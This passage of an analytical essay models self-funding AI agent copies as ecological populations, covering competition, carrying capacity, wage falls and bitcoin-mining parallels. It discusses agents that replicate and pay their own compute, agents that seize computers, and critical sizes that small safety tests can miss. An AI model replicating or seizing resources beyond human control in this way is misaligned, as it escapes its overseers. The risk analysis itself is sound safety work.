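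Tilman analyses two resources by plotting one on each axis of a graph and drawing a zero-growth line through every combination at which a population neither grows nor shrinks. The population grows at points beyond the line and shrinks at points between it and the origin.

For copies that take whatever task they find first, Holling's argument about searching and working gives the line exactly. Let R₁ and R₂ be the numbers of open tasks of the two kinds, and R₁* and R₂* the levels at which the lineage would break even on one kind alone. The zero-growth line is

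R₁/R₁* + R₂/R₂* = 1

The break-even line runs straight from R₁* on one axis to R₂* on the other. For example, a lineage just breaks even if it has half the writing tasks it would need if it did only writing, plus half the coding tasks it would need if it did only coding.

In this example, two lineages, writers and coders, have the original pay, working time and costs. The writers find writing jobs at the usual rate and coding jobs half as fast, so they would break even with 75 open writing jobs alone or 150 open coding jobs alone. The coders would need 150 writing jobs or 75 coding jobs. The two break-even lines cross where 50 jobs of each kind are open, since 50/75 + 50/150 = 1, and only there can both lineages hold steady.

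If clients post 60 writing jobs and 40 coding jobs an hour, the market settles at about 250 writers and 50 coders, and neither group can displace the other. Writers take two writing jobs for every coding job, so when there are too many of them, they mostly use up the work they depend on, and coders lose less. Coders limit themselves in the same way.

Even if the lines cross, the two lineages can coexist only if the mix of new jobs suits both. In this example, between 35 and 65 of every 100 new jobs must be writing jobs. If clients post 80 writing jobs and 20 coding jobs, the writers also take so much of the coding work that the coders die out.

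A generalist can displace both specialists without being the best at either kind of work. Suppose a third lineage breaks even on 90 open jobs of either kind, which makes it worse at writing than the writers and worse at coding than the coders. With 50 of each open, its sum is 50/90 + 50/90 = 1.11, so it grows. If writing makes up 60% of new jobs, about 54 writing jobs and 36 coding jobs are open once the generalist's population has settled. The writers' sum is then 0.96 and the coders' 0.84, so both decline. General-purpose language models are much like this third lineage. Specialists would survive against them only with a larger advantage in their own kind of work, or in a market where one kind of work makes up most of the demand.

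### Compute, accounts and clients

Money from one job can replace money from another, but a copy also needs a machine to run on, an account or wallet that can receive payment, and some way to reach buyers, and none of these can replace another. Ecologists call such resources essential, and the scarcest one sets the rate of growth. For example, the OpenLife agent sami had money for compute every day but had lost its ways of reaching buyers, so more compute would not have helped it.

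The zero-growth line for two essential resources is L-shaped. Its corner marks the smallest amount of each resource that the population can live on. If only one resource increases from there, the levels move along an arm of the L and growth stays at zero.

Suppose a payment company approves one new account an hour, every new copy needs its own account, and an account closes for good when its copy is removed. With a removal rate of 0.5% an hour, the market can never hold more than 200 copies, because at that number one copy is removed each hour and the company approves one new account. These copies would have 200 open tasks and earn $4 an hour but need only $3, so their savings would accumulate. Better pay or cheaper machines would not increase the number of copies.

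Accounts would also decide which lineage wins. The R* rule still applies, but the resource is now unused approvals, so the winner is the lineage that can persist with the fewest of them available. It might be the one best at passing the company's checks, or the one that loses accounts least often. The first lineage could beat its cheaper rival this way.

Two lineages can coexist on two essential resources if each is limited by a different one. Tilman showed this in the 1970s with *Asterionella* and another diatom, *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. *Asterionella* needs less phosphate and *Cyclotella* needs less silicate. *Asterionella* won when the ratio of silicate to phosphate was very high, and *Cyclotella* won when it was very low. At ratios in between, they coexisted, with phosphate limiting *Cyclotella* and silicate limiting *Asterionella*.

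As with substitutable tasks, for both competitors to persist, each must also use relatively more of whatever limits its own growth. If each instead uses relatively more of what limits the other, whichever becomes common first keeps the other out, so an early start matters as much as efficiency. This could happen if a lineage short of clients opened accounts in bulk while a lineage short of accounts took on far more jobs than it needed.

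### How many lineages can share a market

The two-resource examples suggest that a steady market can support at most as many lineages as there are limiting resources. Each surviving lineage must have a growth rate of exactly zero, which gives one equation per lineage. The unknowns are the levels of the limiting resources. With three lineages and two resources, there are three equations in two unknowns, which have no solution except by coincidence.

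Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, reaches a similar bound from economics: with m binding constraints, at most m types of instance survive. The paper describes "strategic replicators", lineages that control a budget of compute and money and decide how many instances of each type to run. An outside process, such as investment, then gives more capacity to lineages with a higher return on compute. Vallier provides a computer-checked proof of the law that contains this bound.

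The bound comes from linear programming, a method for finding the highest return under fixed limits. Suppose a lineage has $300 an hour to spend and room for 100 instances. A planner costs $5 an hour and returns $9, while an executor costs $1 and returns $3. If the lineage runs only planners, it can afford 60, which return $540. If it runs only executors, they fill the room but return just $300. Fifty of each use up both the money and the room, and return $600. Adding a third type that costs $3 and returns $5.50 would lower the total, because the money and room it took would have earned more from planners and executors. Vallier expects such pairings of an expensive type with a cheap one, which the paper calls barbells, to be common.

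Vallier's bound applies to the types within a portfolio that someone has chosen for the best return. A single lineage may run several of these types, whereas the chemostat bound applies to separate populations that nobody has chosen and that take work from each other. Vallier also assumes additive returns and linear constraints, but income from a crowded task pool isn't linear. The two different arguments give the same number, which is some reason to trust the bound, but both leave out changes over time.

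Ranking lineages by return on compute can also give the wrong winner if the return leaves out the cost of replacing copies. With 75 tasks open, the cheap rival earns three times its running cost, while the first lineage earns one and a half times. If the rival's start-up cost were $240 instead of $120, these ratios would not change, but its R* would be 142 and it would lose.

Another of Vallier's laws is that selection raises average fitness, as long as the types don't harm one another too much. Copies that share a task pool seem to break that condition. If fitness means growth per copy, average fitness in the contest between the first lineage and its rival falls from about 0.8% an hour to zero as the market fills, even though selection leaves only the more frugal lineage.

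Only scarce resources count towards the limit. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* analyses a turbidostat, a vessel like a chemostat in which the operator speeds up the flow whenever the cells become too dense. If the operator keeps the number of cells very low, they eat little of the food, and the species that grows fastest on the fresh feed eliminates the other. This happens even with two kinds of food, because neither is ever scarce. A platform that let in only a handful of AI copies, and removed them faster whenever they multiplied, would be a turbidostat. The first lineage would beat the frugal rival on such a platform because the pool would stay nearly full.

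Limiting resources are hard to count in a labour market. The Remote Labor Index sorts projects into 23 kinds of work, which could support up to 23 lineages if each kind acted as a separate resource. But if an agent that is good at one kind is usually good at the rest, the zero-growth lines of different lineages rarely cross, and one lineage may win nearly all the work.

More lineages can survive if the market never reaches a steady state. Robert Armstrong and Richard McGehee showed in 1980 that two predators can live indefinitely on a single kind of prey if the populations keep cycling. One predator gains when prey is abundant and the other when it is scarce, and each predator's gains and losses cancel out over a full cycle. Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing found in 1999 that competition for three or more essential resources can by itself produce oscillations, sometimes chaotic ones, that allow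 many more species than resources to persist. They proposed this to explain why a lake or sea with only a few nutrients contains so many kinds of algae.

The first lineage and its rival seem suited to this kind of coexistence, because the first grows faster than the rival when more than about 270 tasks are open and slower when fewer are. A steady inflow of tasks produces no cycles in their market, but the number of open tasks would still fluctuate because clients post less work at weekends and in holiday seasons.

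However, fluctuations alone would not save the first lineage. The pattern that favours it most alternates between unlimited work and none. Under that pattern, the rival neither grows nor shrinks over time if work is unlimited for 55% of the hours. The first lineage grows by 1% an hour during those hours but shrinks by 1.5% an hour during the rest, for an average loss of about 0.13% an hour. To avoid shrinking overall even under that pattern, it would have to cut its spending when there is no work from $2 an hour to about $1.44. An agent that switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low, as Conway Research's automatons do, might manage that.

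## Crowding and the largest population a task market can support

Once a lineage wins a task market, its copies compete mainly with one another, and their number eventually stops growing. In the worked example, it stops at 308 copies. This is the market's carrying capacity, the population at which births equal losses. Ecologists call the slowdown before that point density dependence, because growth per individual depends on how many individuals share the supply.

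### The logistic equation

The simplest kind of density dependence is a straight line. Growth per individual starts at a rate r when the population is tiny and falls evenly to zero at the carrying capacity, N*. (Ecologists usually write K for the carrying capacity, but K already stands for the half-saturation constant here.) This gives the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

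dN/dt = rN(1 − N/N*)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve. The population grows almost exponentially at first, adds the most individuals per hour at half its capacity, and then levels off.

Food doesn't appear in the logistic equation, but Lindström (2026), in *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, derives it from the chemostat. The derivation assumes that growth is proportional to nutrient and never levels off, as if cells needed no time to handle their food. Because the pump removes nutrient and cells at the same rate, the nutrient left in the vessel plus the nutrient that went into the cells settles at the concentration of the feed. Each additional cell therefore lowers the nutrient, and with it the growth rate, by the same amount. If cells grow at bS per hour, then

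growth per cell = b(S_in − X/Y) − D

This is a straight line that reaches zero at X = Y(S_in − D/b), the steady state of the chemostat.

Copies don't meet either condition, and the two departures bend the line in opposite directions. Tasks and copies disappear at different rates, which makes early crowding worse. If tasks took no time, the first ten copies in the example would halve the pool and so halve their own income. But tasks take two hours, so the first copies hardly notice that the pool is shrinking. The second effect is the stronger one for most of the example's range:

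| Copies | Growth per copy per hour, task model | Logistic with the same r and N* |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| 110 | 0.77% | 0.57% |
| 200 | 0.50% | 0.31% |
| 270 | 0.17% | 0.11% |
| 308 | 0 | 0 |

A lineage would take 19 days to grow from 10 copies to 200 under the logistic equation, compared with 16 days in the task model. The logistic equation also overestimates the time needed to recover two-thirds of a small loss, giving 113 hours instead of 78.

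Orr and colleagues measured how far real bacteria depart from the straight line. They fitted a version of the logistic in which N/N* is raised to a power θ, where θ = 1 gives the ordinary equation. For *E. coli* they estimated θ at 4.55, with a 95% interval from 2.32 to 8.38. At 4.55, bacteria at half their maximum density still grow at 96% of their full rate, while the logistic predicts 50%. The example copies fall between these values, growing at 76% of their full rate at half capacity.

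The logistic is more accurate for a lineage only just above the washout threshold, because the pool changes little between the first copy and the last. If expected pay were $6.50 instead of $10, the market would support 87 copies, and at half that number the logistic would understate growth by less than a fifth, compared with a third in the original example. The logistic is also hard to reject with data from a population near its capacity. Lindström finds that tests detect the curvature of logistic growth only if the data include spells of low population, which are rare once the capacity is large.

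Any equation in which growth depends on N alone relies on the supply adjusting much faster than the population. Mirrahimi, Perthame and Wakano (2012), in *Direct competition results from strong competition for limited resource*, prove that this simplification is accurate for a chemostat-type model when supply is fast enough. The task pool does adjust much faster than the number of copies, so the simplification is reasonable here. Adding a lag to the logistic to represent the time a new copy needs to find customers requires more care. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) shows that a standard delayed logistic behaves in much more complicated ways than the delayed chemostat it is supposed to represent, so any cycles it predicts might come from the simplification and not from the market.

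### Supply divided by upkeep

The logistic equation takes the carrying capacity as given. The task model derives it from supply and cost. As a formula, the earlier calculation of 308 copies is

N* = v(I − eR*)/(c + mk)

The numerator is the pay for all the tasks that don't expire, and the denominator is the upkeep of one copy, including replacements. If no tasks expired, the capacity would be 333, so in this example the capacity is roughly the money flowing into the niche divided by the upkeep of one copy.

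The early growth rate is a poor guide to the carrying capacity. *A General Approach to the Modelling of Trophic Chains* derives the logistic equation from the conservation of matter and finds that a richer supply of food raises the growth rate and the carrying capacity in the same proportion. This holds only if individuals can always use more food. In the example, the first copies are already busy nearly all the time, so if clients posted twice as many tasks, the capacity would rise from 308 to 642 copies, but the early growth rate would rise only from 0.88% to 0.94% an hour.

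*Population and Inequality Dynamics in Simple Economies* (Stevenson, 2021) tests the same division in a simulation. Identical agents live on a grid of 2,500 squares, each of which grows one unit of food per cycle and holds at most four. An agent moves to the square with the most food that it can see, eats the food there, and may reproduce if it has enough food and an empty square next to it. The predicted capacity is 2,500/4 = 625 agents if each needs four units per cycle, and 833 if each needs three.

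The simulated populations settled below these figures because agents didn't reach all the food in time, and full squares stop growing food. The shortfall was worse at an upkeep of four because agents could never save for a bad cycle. Stevenson's formula also leaves out the resources used for births and the savings lost when agents die. The copy model includes replacement costs in mk, and ignoring them would raise the upper limit from 333 copies to 500. In Stevenson (2022), *Towards Eusociality Using an Inverse Agent Based Model*, the agents' behaviour could evolve, and some populations then stayed well above the predicted capacity. Supply divided by upkeep is therefore a good first estimate, but only for agents that behave as the formula assumes.

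In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) simulated a population much closer to self-funding copies, without a fixed supply. They wrote software for servers that share media files, pay their own rent in bitcoin and set up more servers when they can afford to. They ran it on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server marketplace, at a rent of €98 per 30 days. In one run, the first server received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, then shrank, and the last server expired on day 153. At that rent, €10,000 buys a total of 3,061 days of server time, however many servers share it. A stock of money supports a population only until it runs out, so it has no carrying capacity.

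In the other run, total income rose in proportion to the number of servers. Each server earned about as much in a large fleet as in a small one, so nothing in the economy could stop growth. Dogariu and Pouwelse had to impose a limit because their workstation couldn't run many more than 60 servers. They suspended all income when the fleet reached 60 and restored it when the fleet fell to 40, and the fleet moved between roughly 40 and 80 for 510 days. Their condition for survival is that income must be at least the number of servers times the rent. Dividing a fixed income by the rent therefore gives the carrying capacity, and an income of €200 a day would support 61 servers.

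### Lower pay as copies underbid one another

So far, crowding has lowered income only by making tasks harder to find, but sellers who are short of work usually also cut their prices. The effect of these cuts is easiest to see in a market where copies are always busy and never have to search, and where pay adjusts until clients want exactly as much work as the copies can do.

Suppose clients post 100 tasks an hour at $20 each and never pay more, because people will do the work for $20. A copy takes two hours per task and clients accept half the results, so it earns an average of $5 an hour. Attempting all 100 tasks each hour takes 200 copies. With fewer than that, there is more work than the copies can do, and they have no reason to lower their price. Once there are more than 200, they can all stay busy only by charging less.

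The population stops growing when each copy earns its upkeep of $3 an hour. That is $6 for a two-hour attempt, or $12 per accepted task. Pay therefore falls from $20 to $12 whatever clients are like. The number of copies at that point depends on how much more work clients want at the lower price. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε is constant,

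tasks per hour = 100 × (20/price)^ε

N* = 200 × (20/12)^ε

| Elasticity | Tasks per hour at $12 | Clients' spending per hour | Copies | Copies if upkeep halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | $775 | 258 | 365 |
| 1 | 167 | $1,000 | 333 | 667 |
| 2 | 278 | $1,667 | 556 | 2,222 |

The number of copies is still clients' spending divided by $3, but spending now depends on the price. When the price falls, the total spending that the copies share shrinks if the elasticity is below one, because clients mainly save money, and grows if it is above one, because they buy so much more.

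If total upkeep halves to $1.50 an hour, pay can fall to $6, and the population is multiplied by 2^ε, which is 1.4, 2 or 4 for ε of 0.5, 1 or 2. The market has a definite cap at given prices, but the cap depends on cost and demand. An estimate of 333 copies could be too low by a factor of nearly seven if compute became cheaper and demand proved more elastic than expected.

Faster work can raise or lower the cap. If copies needed one hour per task instead of two, pay could again fall to $6, but the same amount of work would also need half as many copies. With an elasticity of 0.5, the population would fall from 258 to 183. With an elasticity of 2, it would double to 1,111.

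The elasticity of demand for agents' work is unknown. Upwork's generative AI contracts rose 90% while income per contract fell 13%, but much of that rise would probably have happened at the old price, because the tools improved over the same period and more clients heard of them. Attributing the whole rise to the lower price gives an elasticity above four, which is therefore probably too high.

The elasticity probably isn't constant either. The first copies to undercut human freelancers can win a lot of existing work with a modest price cut, so demand for their work is elastic. Once copies do most of that work, their number can grow only if clients want more work in total, and a company that needs one logo won't buy ten because they are cheap. If demand stopped responding to price, the market would support 200 copies however little they cost to run.

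### Dearer compute

Copies may also crowd one another by bidding up the price of machines. The 308 copies in the example spend only about $617 an hour on compute, far too little to affect the price at a large cloud company. A much larger population might raise the price, and so might a small one if only a few hosts are willing to rent to it.

Suppose the elasticity of demand is one and the willing hosts have room for only 250 copies. With 250 copies working, pay is $16 a task and each copy earns $4 an hour. It needs $1 of that for replacements, so it can pay $3 in rent instead of $2. Copies competing for machines bid the rent up to $3, and the population stops growing at 250 instead of 333. Clients still spend $1,000 an hour, but the money that would have supported more copies goes to the hosts as higher rent.

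Copies also have to outbid everyone else who wants machines and electricity. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) describes bitcoin miners turning their power capacity over to AI data centres. One of them, Hut 8, has AI contracts worth $26.6 billion. If other users of AI can pay more for that capacity than self-funding copies can, a boom in AI raises the copies' running cost even when there are few copies.

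Human help is another input that may not grow with the population. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI instances that share a technology can fail together, and people restore some of them. The supply of human restoration is limited, so as the AI population grows, less is available for each instance. For example, suppose a population of 100 copies loses one every two hours. A developer who could restart one copy an hour free of charge would save every lost copy. At the same loss rate per copy, a population of 400 would lose two an hour, and the developer would save only half of them.

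### Hanson's wage argument

The economist Robin Hanson reached the same break-even condition from the theory of wages. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he supposes that engineers learn to run a model of a particular person's brain on a computer before they can write human-level AI from scratch. Such an "upload" could copy itself, and the copy would have all the original's training and be ready to work at once.

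Hanson imagines an upload who is a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more beings like herself. She might still accept a loan to pay for a copy if she expects the copy's wages to repay it and leave enough for a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for a copy. Even a few such lawyers could push wages down this far, since the copies of one could fill much of the profession. Lawyers who insisted on higher wages would lose their jobs, although the total number of lawyers had risen.

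Hanson suggests that copying might stop at a "values limit", where almost no capable upload thinks another copy worth making at the going wage. Otherwise it continues to a subsistence limit, where copies couldn't cover their costs on a lower wage. Hanson doesn't expect the values limit to last, because the population would increasingly descend from those willing to work for the least. A software agent has no values limit unless someone builds one in or the lineage deliberately restrains its copying. Without one, its population should grow straight to the subsistence limit.

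In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke the final wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. The first is the running cost c. Hanson's list leaves out the replacement cost mk, which is a third of the upkeep in the worked example. The copy model has no training share because it assumes that the developer has already paid for the agent and doesn't need the money back. That assumption matters in a small market. If an agent cost $100,000 to develop, the share for each of 308 copies would be about $325, more than a new copy costs to start.

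The argument depends on clients not caring which copy they hire. In a post at Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan restated Hanson's conclusion and explained it by saying that intelligent machines would be cheap, near-perfect substitutes for one another and for people. A copy with a good reputation or a loyal client could keep earning more than its upkeep. Hanson also allowed that a large family of similar minds might do badly in trades that depend on creativity.

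Wages can be low even when the population is large or the economy is rich. In the always-busy example, copies earn $3 an hour at every elasticity, whether there are 258 of them or 556. Hanson expects total wealth to rise as wages fall, because many more workers are producing.

### Bitcoin mining after its reward cuts

Nobody has yet watched self-funding agents fill a market, but bitcoin miners have been through something similar several times. Miners run machines that guess solutions to a puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner finds a solution, adds a block of transactions to the public record, and receives new bitcoins plus the fees from those transactions. Roughly every two weeks, the network's software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep to that pace. Adding machines therefore leaves the total payment unchanged and gives each machine a smaller share, as in the always-busy market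 with an elasticity of exactly one.

Anyone can buy machines and start mining. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) works out that if all miners had the same costs, they would keep joining until their total spending equalled the total reward, leaving no profit. When costs differ, the least efficient miner still running is the one close to quitting. Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, also find that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources miners use. Prat and Walter (2021) provide good evidence that real miners behave this way. In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, they accurately forecast the network's computing power from bitcoin's exchange rate, using a model based on free entry.

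Bitcoin miners crowd one another as copies would. In June 2023 the mining puzzle reached record difficulty, and Fortune (2023) reported that competition was reducing profit margins. The mining reward, which halves about every four years, was due to halve the next year. An executive at the mining firm Foundry estimated that bitcoin's price would then have to reach $50,000 to $60,000 for miners to keep the same margins.

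The cut in April 2024 reduced the daily reward from 900 bitcoins to 450 (Pan, 2024). Within three weeks, miners' daily revenue per unit of computing power had dropped by 29% from its level at the previous difficulty adjustment, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashrate Drops Below 600 EH/s Following Hashprice All-Time Lows* (2024). Miners with inefficient machines were losing money and unplugged them. The network's computing power fell below 600 exahashes, or 600 billion billion guesses, per second, and the puzzle was due to become about 6% easier. In July, miners were still switching off machines, and difficulty was expected to drop by a further 5%, according to The Defiant's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Set for Second Biggest Drop Since FTX Collapse*.

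These are small responses to the loss of half the reward. After the previous cut, in May 2020, computing power fell significantly but rose again a week later, without a comparable rise in bitcoin's price. *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption* (2021) notes that transaction fees, which the cut didn't affect, made up as much as 20% of miners' reward on some days.

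Miners are probably slow to leave mainly because they own their machines. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) separates operating costs, such as electricity, from the capital cost of the hardware. A newcomer joins only if revenue will cover both. A miner who already owns the hardware loses less by running it than by switching it off, as long as revenue covers the electricity. Revenue can therefore fall well below the level that attracts newcomers before many miners leave.

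Copies that rent their compute would leave much faster. If the inflow of tasks in the original example suddenly halved, the 308 copies would each earn about $1.55 an hour, less than their running cost of $2. About a sixth of them would disappear in the first day, and the population would settle at 142.

Mining also shows that a cap can move a long way within eighteen months. The network grew from below 600 exahashes per second in May 2024 to more than 1,000 by late 2025, although the reward in bitcoins was still half what it had been. Bitcoin's price had risen, and newer machines made more guesses for the same electricity. By late July 2026 the network had shrunk to about 868 exahashes per second with no new cut in the reward, and the puzzle was 19.9% easier than at its peak in November 2025. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* links the decline to poor mining profits and the better returns from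 AI data centres.

Bitcoin mining is most useful as evidence about free entry among AI copies. It can't show whether they will find customers, because the Bitcoin network pays miners for every valid block without their having to find a buyer.

### New kinds of work

The economy keeps creating new kinds of work, which would raise any cap on the number of copies but do little for their income. An agent that makes logos today might manage a company's accounts next year, and clients will want things that nobody sells yet. But Hanson's uploads would enter any trade whose wage, after training costs, was above their minimum, so a new trade would fill up like the old ones.

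A steadily growing market would be almost as crowded as a fixed one. If the inflow of tasks in the original example doubled every year, each copy would need only an extra 1.6 cents of surplus an hour for the population to keep pace, so copies would earn about $3.02 an hour instead of $3.00. Copies would keep earning the $4.76 of an untouched pool only if the market grew as fast as uncrowded copies multiply, doubling every 79 hours.

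The cap can rise indefinitely only if clients' spending on copies' work keeps growing relative to upkeep. Cheaper compute can't achieve this alone. Even if compute were free, each copy in the example would still need $1 an hour for replacements, and at an elasticity of one the market would support 1,000 copies instead of 333. Reducing upkeep further would require lower start-up costs or fewer shutdowns. Spending on copies' work can grow for a while as they take work from people, but once they have most of it, spending grows only as fast as clients' budgets, which take about 23 years to double at 3% a year.

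The objection is much stronger if the copies' own work creates demand for more of it. They might help clients start businesses that then hire copies, or hosts might spend part of the rent they collect on copies' services. Suppose clients outside the population spend $1,000 an hour regardless, and each running copy leads to a further g dollars an hour of such spending. Then

N* = 1,000/(3 − g)

With g = $1 the market supports 500 copies, and with g = $2 it supports 1,000. Once g reaches $3, demand no longer limits the population, because each copy adds at least as much to the demand for copies' work as it costs to keep. The equivalent in a chemostat would be bacteria that produced their own nutrient as fast as they consumed it.

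Even such a population would need machines and electricity. Hanson's uploads could multiply only as fast as factories made new hardware and someone paid for it. If they multiplied faster, they would bid up the rent on the existing machines until each copy's surplus was gone.

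## Copies that cooperate

In the model so far, copies affect one another only by competing for work. But copies of one agent can also help each other by sharing notes, tools and code at almost no cost, and by pooling their money. Sharing knowledge can give a lineage a minimum size, below which it dies out even in a market where no work has yet been taken. Pooling money lets the lineage stop copying while its copies still make a profit.

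### The Allee effect

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better as their numbers rise. Under a weak Allee effect, small populations still grow, but more slowly, while under a strong one, populations below a critical size shrink.

Crawley and Tanaka show how collaboration could produce a strong Allee effect among AI agents. Their agents take over computers instead of renting them, but the population mathematics doesn't depend on that. All N agents work together on each attempt to add more agents, and the population changes according to

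τ dN/dt = N[κ p(N) − μ]

Here τ is the average length of an attempt, p(N) is the chance that it succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents that disappear during an attempt. The population grows when p(N) exceeds the break-even probability, μ/κ.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Each further level multiplies the number of paths to explore, so a group has to grow by a constant factor to reach one level deeper. They assume that each level turns the same fraction of the remaining failures into successes. This gives

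p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents. The collaboration gain, β, measures how much extra members help, since doubling the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even probability is 20%, and β is 0.035. Each doubling then removes only 2.4% of the remaining failures, but enough doublings make up the difference:

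N_crit = 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see a shrinking population, although 500 of the same agents would grow.

The figure of 463 is very sensitive to β, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is nearly 29 here. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The fitted gains ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers unchanged, the critical size for these gains ranges from about 90 to about 1,800. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that their formula is plausible, because each fit uses only three group sizes and the test didn't involve adding agents.

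### A minimum size in a limited market

Crawley and Tanaka's agents never run short of computers, but copies do run short of paid work. Let p(N) be the chance that a client accepts a copy's work when there are N copies, and suppose it rises with N because copies share what they learn. Each task takes two hours and pays $30 if the client accepts the result, and copies never have to search for tasks. A busy copy earns an average of $15 × p(N) an hour. Its upkeep is $3 an hour, as before, so it breaks even when clients accept 20% of its work. With Crawley and Tanaka's values for p(N), the critical size is again 463. The table shows hourly income per copy at three levels of supply of work.

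| Copies | Chance of acceptance | Unlimited tasks | 1,000 tasks an hour | 100 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 200 | 18% | $2.64 | $2.64 | $2.64 |
| 463 | 20% | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.30 |
| 2,000 | 24% | $3.60 | $3.60 | $0.36 |
| 2,450 | 25% | $3.68 | $3.00 | $0.30 |
| 4,000 | 26% | $3.87 | $1.94 | $0.19 |

With 1,000 tasks an hour, copies break even at two population sizes. The smaller, 463, is unstable because the lineage grows if it has slightly more copies and shrinks if it has slightly fewer. The larger, 2,450, is stable because further copies would have to share the same work. With 100 tasks an hour, there is only enough work to keep 200 copies busy, and 200 copies are too few to do it well. Income never reaches the $3 needed to break even, so the lineage dies out whatever its starting size. The lineage needs about 232 tasks an hour to persist.

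Yeast that feeds on table sugar behaves like the lineage with 1,000 tasks an hour. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* describes cultures in which growth per cell is negative at low and high densities and greatest in between. Sparse cells can't break down enough sugar for one another, and crowded cells run out of sugar.

Ecologists often add a strong Allee effect to the logistic equation with an extra factor:

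dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/N*)

where A is the critical size. *A Logistic-Harvest Model with Allee Effect under Multiplicative Noise* (2020) describes the possible outcomes when A is below the carrying capacity: the population settles either at zero or at N*, depending on which side of A it starts. But the equation fails when the carrying capacity falls below A. *Allee effect in models of interacting species* (2021) points out that the population should then die out, whereas in the equation it settles at A. In the example with 100 tasks an hour, this shortcut would wrongly predict a stable population of 463. Calculating income from the supply of work avoids the mistake.

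A minimum size also makes a collapse hard to reverse. *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect* (Vet, Gelens and Gonze, 2020) models two species in a chemostat that each produce a nutrient the other needs. As the dilution rate was raised in steps of 0.08, both species survived at 0.16 but washed out at 0.24. They didn't recover when the rate returned to 0.16, only when it fell to 0.08. The same could happen to the lineage with 1,000 tasks an hour. If hosts raised the removal rate from 0.5% to 0.9% an hour, upkeep would be $3.80, more than copies earn at any population size. Once fewer than 463 copies were left, the lineage would keep shrinking even if hosts returned to 0.5%. The non-cooperating copies in the original example would grow back from a handful.

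A developer with enough money could start above the threshold. At $200 each, 463 copies cost $92,600. Growth would be slow at first, since even 500 copies would increase by only about 0.4% a day.

### When working together pays

There is good evidence that large groups of agents can do better work than one agent. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents rebuild well-known programs from scratch in six hours, without a central manager. Each agent chose its own part of the job, posted what it found and merged its code with the rest. Across five very hard programs, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. The share for one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024. If we treat these shares as success rates, the collaboration gains are about 0.026 and 0.056, close to the value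 in Crawley and Tanaka's example.

But copies that pay for their own compute could rarely afford to work like this. If a client paid in proportion to the tests passed, 1,024 agents would earn 1.6 times as much as one agent on the pandoc job, at perhaps hundreds of times the cost. Crawley and Tanaka's agents don't have this problem because a joint success lets every member of the group add new agents. The equivalent in paid work is a discovery that every copy can use on its own jobs, such as a better way to check a drawing before sending it to the client. A lineage that pays for its own compute is therefore more likely to have a minimum size if its copies share knowledge than if they work on the same job.

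Teams of agents can do worse than a single agent given the same amount of compute. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using the same tools and compute. The best team beat a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%. Cooperation may therefore matter less as individual agents improve.

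Crawley and Tanaka also tried less favourable assumptions about teamwork. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, so that useful work grows only as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population can grow only between about 760 and 2,600 agents, even with unlimited resources. Such congestion is realistic. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed, and links this to redundant output, too little variety and coordination overhead.

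### Testing larger groups

If a critical size exists, a safety test on a few agents can miss it. Crawley and Tanaka therefore propose "ecological red teaming", in which testers measure a group's losses and how its ability to add agents changes with its size. They also propose "population pacing", in which developers increase the number of agents gradually in a controlled environment and keep deployments below the estimated critical size. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

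Laboratories would have to repeat the estimate for every new model. In the example, if 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90.

Testing only small groups would also require many trials. The formula predicts that the success rate rises from 10% with 16 agents to 12.2% with 32, and a tester would need roughly 3,300 attempts at each size to detect that difference reliably. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take about 270 attempts at each size, though each attempt by the larger group would cost more. For copies that buy their own compute, testers should measure profit per copy as well as success, since a larger group may do better work and still lose money.

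### One owner or open access

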